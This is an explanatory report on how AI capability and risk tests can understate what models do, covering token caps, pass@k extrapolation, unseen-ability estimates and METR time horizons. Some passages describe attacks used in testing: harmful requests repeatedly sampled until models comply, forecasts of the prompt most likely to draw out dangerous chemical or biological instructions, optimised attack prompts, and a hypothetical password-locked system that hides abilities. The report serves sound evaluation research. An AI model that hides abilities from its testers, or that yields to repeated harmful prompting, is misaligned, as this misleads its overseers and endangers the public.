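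These late successes were not especially expensive. The average run cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. An attacker might well pay that for a single break-in, but a tester running many tasks several times each would pay much more.

Later work by AISI expressed the effect as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated from a fitted curve.

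The cap also made progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the larger budget. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed cap therefore stops the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured growth because newer models have the most to gain on those tasks.

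A low token cap does not always reduce scores much. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the same suite with only 2.5 million tokens. More tokens could hardly have raised their scores, and the tasks were too short to show where these models begin to fail. Extra budget may also help less with defensive work than with attacks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success at Cybench's hacking exercises rose with the budget, but larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS, which tests how well models investigate security incidents.

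### When more room changed nothing

In January 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published a joint exercise in testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part, in which staff from the UK, the European Commission and Australia tested two unnamed open models. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in the hacking benchmark Cybench and the 79 easier tasks in another, Intercode, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

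When the institutes doubled the token limit on Cybench to 5 million, Model E's success rate barely changed, even though it had hit the earlier limit in about 81% of its failures, compared with 19% for Model F. Those shares alone would suggest that Model E had a good deal to gain from more tokens, and the worst-case bounds on its success rate had been about 10% and 83%. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively and that the limit had not caused its failures.

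That conclusion is sound for the next 2.5 million tokens but weaker for larger budgets, since the late successes in AISI's cyber tests came between 10 and 50 million tokens, though with other models and tasks. Model F's share of capped runs was only 19% because it usually called a tool for giving up long before the limit, so the low share doesn't show that it had tried everything it could.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) is mainly about when to restart a struggling agent, but it also tested the effect of allowing more model calls on individual tasks. Jain and Vedam took four software repair tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had failed in all five attempts, each limited to 30 model calls, and made five new attempts at each task with a limit of 60 calls.

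One of the 20 new attempts succeeded, but at call 17, well within the old limit of 30. The earlier failures on that task were therefore partly due to luck. No attempt succeeded between calls 31 and 60. Jain and Vedam calculate a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the chance of such a late success. Their calculation treats the 20 attempts as independent, although the attempts cover only four tasks.

But most attempts used only some of the extra calls. Seventeen ended because the model produced three invalid tool calls in a row, 14 of them after call 30. Only two reached call 60, and both failed. Two failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the model could do with 60 working calls.

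A follow-up experiment partly closes this gap. After three invalid calls, the researchers cleared the conversation but kept the agent's edited files, and let the model continue with its remaining calls. This reset occurred in 18 of 20 attempts, and invalid calls no longer ended any run. None of the 20 attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the reset. Removing the formatting problem therefore did not uncover a hidden success, though the agent may have been stuck with bad edits made before the reset.

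The right cap also depends on the model. On seven other tasks, Luna succeeded in 29 of 35 attempts, each time within 16 calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 24 of 35, often after many more calls. Using the recorded runs, Jain and Vedam estimated that restarting after 16 calls would lower DeepSeek's success rate from 69% to 26% and raise Luna's slightly. A tester who chose the cap based on Luna's runs would have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

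Agents can also waste a large enough budget by planning its use badly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens and ten hours to label millions of items, such as product listings. The agents could check how much they had left at any time. In 31 of 60 runs, they still did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to label a sample and train a small model on it.

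### Replaying a run and setting a real limit

Testers seldom pay for a new set of runs at every token limit. The institutes tested two limits and used the records of their runs to calculate results at others. At each of these other limits, they counted a run as a success only if it had succeeded within that many tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this method because the model, task and run stay the same, so luck can't explain the difference between two limits.

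Replay assumes that the system would have acted the same way under a lower token cap. An agent informed of a 200,000-token cap might use a quicker method, skip its checks or submit a rough answer early. It could score above the replayed curve at that cap, or below it if it rushes. The 56-point gain on GPQA shows how large the difference can be. A replay at 4,000 tokens counts an unfinished response as a failure, although the model could often answer if prompted to stop.

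Telling a system about a limit may have no effect. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained to follow a stated budget largely ignored it. To measure how a system performs under a real limit, a tester has to impose it, tell the system about it, and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

Replay methods also differ in when they credit a success. Suppose an agent finds the right answer after 800,000 tokens and spends another 2 million checking it. At a cap of 1 million, the institutes' method counts this as a failure because it uses the run's total, while McFadyen and colleagues count it as a success because they use the point at which the agent first submitted the right answer. Under both methods, a success at one cap counts at every higher cap, so the curves can never fall as the cap rises, even though real agents can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen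 and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

### Models trained under a cap

A model may gain nothing from extra room because it learned during training not to use it. Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct final answers. To save money, they cap the length of each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer gets no reward.

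Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in this way with a cap of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. At the larger cap, the trained model's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. The same reversal appeared in two other small models and in all 18 of the main training runs.

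The researchers call this budget internalization. They tried to undo it by deleting the trained model's answer, adding the word "Wait" and having the model continue, up to four times. This did not raise its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token cap, so the model had not merely learned to stop too soon.

The cause seems to be training on reasoning that the cap had cut short, or that the model had learned to cut short itself, rather than training on short solutions in general. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the model on correct solutions that were naturally under 4,000 tokens, it scored 4.3 points above the original with 64,000 tokens. When they used longer solutions that they had cut at about 4,000 tokens and forced to a correct answer, it scored 38.4 points below the original.

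A tester can easily misread such a model. One version, trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, scored 56.5% at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, while the original model reached 78.8%. The plateau is real for the trained version as tested, but it doesn't show the most that people could get from the model if they also have the original, or if the permitted elicitation includes further training. The models in these experiments were small, and the effect was much weaker outside mathematics. On GPQA, the version trained at 8,000 tokens lost only 2.2 points at the largest cap.

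### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about caps began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could steadily increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high with few disks and fell to zero as the number grew. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. The researchers took this as a collapse of reasoning.

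Alex Lawsen answered the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Lawsen argued that they had run into output limits, or had stopped because they recognized that the list would be too long. Models did well when he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, had no solution.

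Arithmetic supports part of this reply. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, 12 disks need 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves and about 82,000 tokens, so a score of zero at 13 disks or more is no evidence about reasoning. But the models were already failing at ten disks, where the full list takes only about 10,000 tokens, and Apple found that the first wrong move often came at around move 100, too early for the limit to explain. The program doesn't settle the matter either, because the method is in many textbooks, and knowing it is different from carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake.

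Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which kept each answer well below the output limit. The models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. However, they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Apple had therefore found a real weakness in the Tower of Hanoi tests, though the output limit exaggerated it at the largest sizes. In the river crossing tests, Apple had counted impossible puzzles as model failures.

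### What testers should report

Much of this dispute could have been avoided if the original scores had included the share of answers that reached the limit at each puzzle size. That share also shows the most that a higher limit could add to a score. At 64,000 tokens, 7% of Qwen3.5-4B's responses to the AIME problems were unfinished. If all of them had been correct once finished, and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen from 79% to about 86%. At 16,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a range of 34% to 100%.

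Runs that ended for reasons other than the token limit should be counted separately. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on four of their five benchmarks, while the token limit ended 8% or fewer. More tokens would have changed nothing for the runs this rule ended unless the researchers had also relaxed it. AISI asks testers to publish every limit they set, including those on turns, time and money.

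Results at several caps show whether the score was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure this from the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 is taken as a sign that growth has nearly stopped. If a system scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10, so the 43% is best read as a lower bound.

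A slope of zero is harder to interpret, because it may rest on very few late successes. Suppose none of 100 independent runs succeeds in the second half of its budget. By the rule of three, the true rate of late success could still be up to 3%, which corresponds to a slope of about 10. Showing with 95% confidence that the slope is below 1 would take about 1,000 runs without a late success. Testers who report a plateau should therefore state how many runs they did and the highest cap they tried.

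## Can abilities not yet seen be estimated from those that were?

Abilities that testers have seen only once or twice carry information about abilities they have not seen at all. Ecologists have used this idea since the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once each, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer in the form that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin worked out in 1956:

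118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

To see why the signs alternate, take a species that Corbet would catch λ times on average in two years, with each catch independent of the others. The chance that he misses it on the first trip and catches it on the second is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …).

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times on the first trip. Adding them up over all species gives the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on, so the calculation doesn't require knowing λ for any species.

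### The chance of something new, and how much is missing

Now suppose that testers run 500 probes with prompts drawn at random from one pool, and that each probe shows one skill. They find 60 distinct skills, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next probe shows a new skill is

f₁/n = 20/500 = 4%,

where f₁ is the number of skills seen exactly once and n is the number of probes. The reasoning is simple. If the testers set one probe aside, its skill is new to the other 499 exactly when it appears nowhere else, and this is true of 20 probes out of 500. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one draw smaller.

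It can still be wrong by chance. A common approximation for the standard error, √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, gives 1.3 percentage points, so the true chance probably lies between 1.5% and 6.5%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much looser. The version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the error, with 95% confidence, below

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n),

which is 23 points for 500 probes. Bringing it down to one point would take about 260,000 probes.

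The ecologist Anne Chao published an estimate of the total number of species in 1984. If S is the number of species seen and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, it is

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 60 + 400/20 = 80.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies such methods to situations a deployed system may meet, notes that Chao's formula gives a lower bound. The formula gives the right total if all the rare skills are equally rare. If some are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen skills is higher than the formula's estimate. Suppose the system has another 1,000 skills, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in any one probe. In 500 probes, the testers would expect to see 0.05 of them, so their counts and the estimate of 80 would almost certainly stay the same, even though the true total would be over 1,000.

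The chance of seeing something new therefore doesn't determine how many unseen things remain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answered a question about oil producers 15 times. The answers seen made up 79% of the total probability, and the example divides the missing 21% among 21 unseen answers with a 1% chance each. The same 21% could equally be divided among 210 answers with a 0.1% chance each.

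Both estimates also depend on what counts as the same skill. If five of the 20 skills seen once were rewordings of common ones, the chance of a new skill would fall from 4% to 3%, and Chao's estimate would fall from 80 to 66. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped some model outputs by the words they shared. This method counts paraphrases as different and inflates f₁, so the paper treats the resulting figures as upper bounds on novelty.

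### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these ideas to language models with a method called KnowSum. It has five steps, which in their test of mathematical knowledge worked as follows:

1. Sampling: they sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time.
2. Checking: they looked up each name on Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki and discarded those they could not find.
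3. Grouping: they treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same web page.
4. Counting: they recorded how many theorems came up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Extrapolating: they estimated how many new theorems would appear in a hundred times as many further draws.

The table shows the results for some of these models, counting only names that include the word "theorem".

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
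|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's estimated total was higher. GPT-4o's counts fell more steeply from theorems named once to those named more often, which suggests that it can name more rare ones. In a literature-search test with only 340 questions, DeepSeek-V3 retrieved slightly more distinct medical terms than GPT-3.5, but its estimated total was a quarter lower.

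These models are now old, and, more seriously, the estimated totals do not measure how much a model knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far stronger at mathematics than the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, yet it named 120 theorems and had an estimated total of only 201. A model that gives nearly the same list each time will score low however much it knows. Li and colleagues also found that clearer instructions, combined with a request for more theorems per response, raised both the number seen and the estimated total. Since what a model knows does not depend on the prompt, KnowSum must be estimating only what the model would eventually say in reply to that prompt. They also point out that a model that can name a theorem may not understand it.

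### How far ahead the counts reach

The hundredfold extrapolation is harder to defend than the counts. Good and Toulmin's formula works well for a second sample no larger than the first. For a sample t times as large, it multiplies the number of species seen i times by t^i, which grows quickly with i when t is greater than 1. If Corbet had planned to return for four years instead of two, the formula would have predicted 8,388 new species. Leaving out the six species he had caught 15 times would have changed the prediction to minus 188,220.

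KnowSum uses a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such methods can predict reliably for t up to roughly the logarithm of n, and that no method can do better for every distribution. Their bound on the mean squared error, measured relative to the largest possible number of new items, is on the order of n^(−1/t). The theorem test had up to 600,000 draws, a number whose natural logarithm is about 13. With that many draws, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound is 0.01 for t = 3, 0.26 for t = 10 and 0.88 for t = 100. For comparison, always guessing half the largest possible number, without using the data, has a worst-case error of 0.25.

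The KnowSum totals could still be right, because the bound covers the worst possible distribution, but the evidence for them comes from much shorter extrapolations. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, and the predictions were accurate for t between 1 and 3. They chose t = 100 partly because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. The formula would produce this levelling off even if the model had an endless supply of rare theorems, because it uses only the first k counts, with k set to 6, 8 or 10, and the weight on each count approaches a fixed limit as t grows (k itself, for items seen once).

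Going further requires an assumption about the rarest items. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier work in assuming that their probabilities fall off as a power law. The number of new items in r times as many further draws is then about

S × [(1 + r)^α − 1], with α = f₁/S.

In the example with 60 skills, α is one third. A hundredfold extrapolation predicts about 219 new skills, for a total of 279, and a ten-thousandfold one predicts a total of nearly 1,300. For the same counts, Chao's formula gives a total of at least 80. Both results are consistent with the data and differ only because of the assumptions behind them about unseen skills.

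Eriksson distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given number of further draws, two questions that people often confuse. One can estimate the second from the counts, and Eriksson shows how to attach a valid margin of error when the further sample is no larger than the original. To estimate the first, as Orlitsky and colleagues note, statisticians have to assume that no item's probability is below some known minimum. That minimum is in doubt for hidden abilities.

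### From a few attempts to many

Testers can also extrapolate over attempts at known tasks. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. If a system has succeeded in s of b attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from b. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 27%. The formula is undefined when k is larger than b, so predicting the result of 10,000 attempts from 100 takes a model of some kind.

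For one task with a fixed success rate, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. At a success rate of 10%, it is about 1 in 38,000 after 100 attempts. The average of this chance over many tasks can shrink far more slowly, because nearly all the remaining failures are eventually on the hardest tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100. For large k, this is a power law in k. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that the curve at large k depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates near zero.

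Researchers often fit a straight line to such results on logarithmic axes and extend it. A line fitted only to small k can be badly wrong at large k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 10, and a line through those two points predicts 0.5% at k = 1,000. The true figure is 5%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first. It is a tenth of the total at k = 1 and nearly all of it at k = 1,000.

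*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The forecasts covered k up to 1,000 and used at most about 100 attempts per problem. Straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method that modelled the spread of success rates was consistently too low at large k. The paper's new method came closest. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and attempts. It also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because learning whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects the forecast.

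The method assumes that every problem has a fixed success rate above 0 and below 1. Its forecast must therefore approach 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows, even if a third of the problems are impossible for the system. A hundred failures at a problem look the same whether its success rate is zero or one in a million. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem, so their test gives no evidence about success rates below about one in 10,000.

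How safe a model looks can depend on how many times it is sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports results for 313 harmful requests, made without any tricks to get round the models' refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B until each request had about 1,000 samples, and less safe after that. The 74% depends on an automatic judge, whose rare mistakes would add up over 10,000 samples.

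### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A company that has tested a few thousand prompts may want to know how its model will respond to the worst of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the highest-risk prompts tested. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model shows a given behaviour, which can be well above zero even if no sampled response has shown it. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to make the forecast.

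For example, suppose that the top 1% of prompts have at least a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the straight line through those two points continues, the highest chance rises to its square root with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The highest chance would then be about 3% among 10,000 prompts and about 18% among 100,000.

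Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate in a single step. In a smaller test that sampled full responses, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

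All these tests used prompts from the same source as the prompts whose results they were meant to predict. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

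Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight well beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on a rare kind, no forecast based on the common ones can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model until its risks follow the line, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment. This makes the new model easier to forecast but leaves the original model's worst case unknown.

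The better forecast also depends on which mistakes matter more. Parulekar and Liu found that their splitting method did best in most cases when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a rival method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Testers looking for a dangerous ability may reasonably prefer overestimates.

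### Does training add abilities or make them likelier?

Large values of k are also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. This training usually raises pass@1. But the 2025 study Limit-of-RLVR, as summarised in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), found that the original model often matches or overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. One interpretation is that training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

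Several later results fit that reading. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small mathematics model was trained and then solved 29 school arithmetic problems that its most likely answer had got wrong before. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. That conclusion is strong for such a small drop, which may be a single problem, since the two rates match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

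The 29 arithmetic problems are also a selected group, since the model was close enough to solving them that a short period of training was sufficient. The same work found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a larger gain from better formatting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests that standard training may stall because the model gets no reward for a problem it never solves, and so learns nothing from it. It argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can overcome this. It tests for a new ability by checking whether problems that went unsolved before training become solvable with the same large number of attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions seems to pass that test, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute. The survey also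 warns that leaked test problems can distort the comparison.

Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow when deciding whether a model has an ability. Like UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, the original model could produce any written solution with enough attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to 10%. With 1,000 attempts, the original model has a 0.1% chance of solving it, and the trained model is almost certain to. With ten million, both are almost certain to. Whether training added an ability therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, and for most practical purposes nobody will pay for ten million.

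If a model solves a problem a few times in 1,000 attempts, further training could probably make it solve that problem reliably. Testers can therefore treat rare successes as an early sign of what a later version may do. If the model never succeeds, even in many attempts, that is weaker evidence about later versions, because training on better examples may still teach it to solve the problem.

### Where the comparison with species breaks down

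All these methods require repeated draws from a source that stays the same, and every item they count must have a fixed, nonzero chance of appearing. Agents that learn from earlier attempts violate the first condition, so Kazdan and colleagues exclude them, along with attackers who adjust each prompt based on the last reply. KnowSum's 600,000 draws were not fully independent either, because they came in lists of 20 and models tend not to repeat themselves within a list. Eriksson shows that some of the methods still work if one treats each list as a single draw, which leaves 30,000 draws.

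In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) consider systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep the ones that pass a check, and retrain on them. They show that the Good–Turing estimate for one batch measures how varied that batch is, not how much remains to be discovered. A model that draws ten items at random from a thousand well-known ones will probably produce ten different items, so the estimate f₁/n is 100% even though all ten were already known. A model that keeps repeating the same three answers will soon give an estimate of zero, however many other valid answers exist.

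The second condition causes the most trouble for hidden abilities. An ability that appears only when the system is asked in an untried way has a zero or negligible chance of turning up in the tests so far, so it leaves no rare sightings to count. A trap that catches only day-flying butterflies provides no information about moths, even if it catches a hundred species of butterfly once each. If the system in the 500-probe example were locked with a password, its counts could still be 60, 20 and 10, and the 4% would still be a fair estimate, but only for the next probe from the same pool.

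Testers can broaden what the estimate covers by also choosing their elicitation methods at random. Suppose they assemble a large pool of prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes, try 40 chosen at random, and find six skills that each appeared under only one method. By the same reasoning as before, the next method drawn from the pool should reveal 6/40, or 0.15, new skills on average. This helps testers decide whether trying more of the pool is worth the effort, but it doesn't apply to methods that nobody thought to include.

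## What can be said about a system that passes the hardest tests available?

The difficulty of the tasks also limits what a test can reveal. If a system solves all 30 tasks in a test, the exact binomial bound puts its success rate on tasks of that kind at 90% or more. A system that could do much harder tasks would get the same score. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, and it is a form of censoring because the score shows only that the system's ability is at least as high as the top of the scale.

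A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

The ceiling is easiest to see in METR's time-horizon measurements, because they use ordinary units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI agents usually finish faster than a person would.

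The version that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which roughly match METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these chances:

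| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is only about 1 hour and 10 minutes here.

A system with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. For example, METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

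### Why the upper end of the interval opens

In the table, the predicted success rate falls by only 19 points between 8 and 30 hours. A small error in the measured success rate on long tasks therefore becomes a large error in the horizon. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a system solves about half of them, the chance selection of tasks gives its success rate a standard error of about nine points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in task length near the middle of this curve.

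The problem gets worse when a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because the curve then crosses 50% beyond the end of the data. If p is the success rate at tasks of length t, rearranging the equation gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

For tasks that take a person 20 hours, this means:

| Success rate at 20-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours | 20 hours |
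| 60% | 30 hours | 39 hours |
| 75% | 60 hours | 125 hours |
| 90% | 180 hours | 779 hours |

If a system solved every task in the suite, a larger h would always fit the data better, so the data would set no upper limit on h.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping: it draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own results and refits the curve each time. Some draws leave out most of the long tasks that the system failed, which makes the fitted horizon very large. The lower end of the interval moves less because the suite has many shorter tasks that the system solved.

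The intervals widened quickly as models improved. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours on this suite, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. The data included 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least some of the time.

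METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only a handful of the 228 tasks are that long. The estimate is higher than the one for Opus 4.6, but its upper limit is lower, a sign of how weakly the data constrain either upper limit. METR published the result in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

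A month later, METR ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still judged, drawing on other evidence, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic also gave METR a small amount of information suggesting that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

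### How much the estimate depends on the curve

A failure at a very easy task can raise the estimate for the hardest ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success at tasks that take a person a few seconds, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. In a note from March 2026, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

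The same note reports results for about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of these choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used a single slope for all systems.

The choice of tasks mattered more. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks that Opus 4.6 solved nearly every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop shows how strongly a small number of tasks can affect the estimate. The original interval is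 so wide that it contains nearly all these variations.

Results on another test suggest that the exact shape of the curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming puzzles to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

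In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned another assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 systems using item-response theory, which was developed for school and psychological tests and estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

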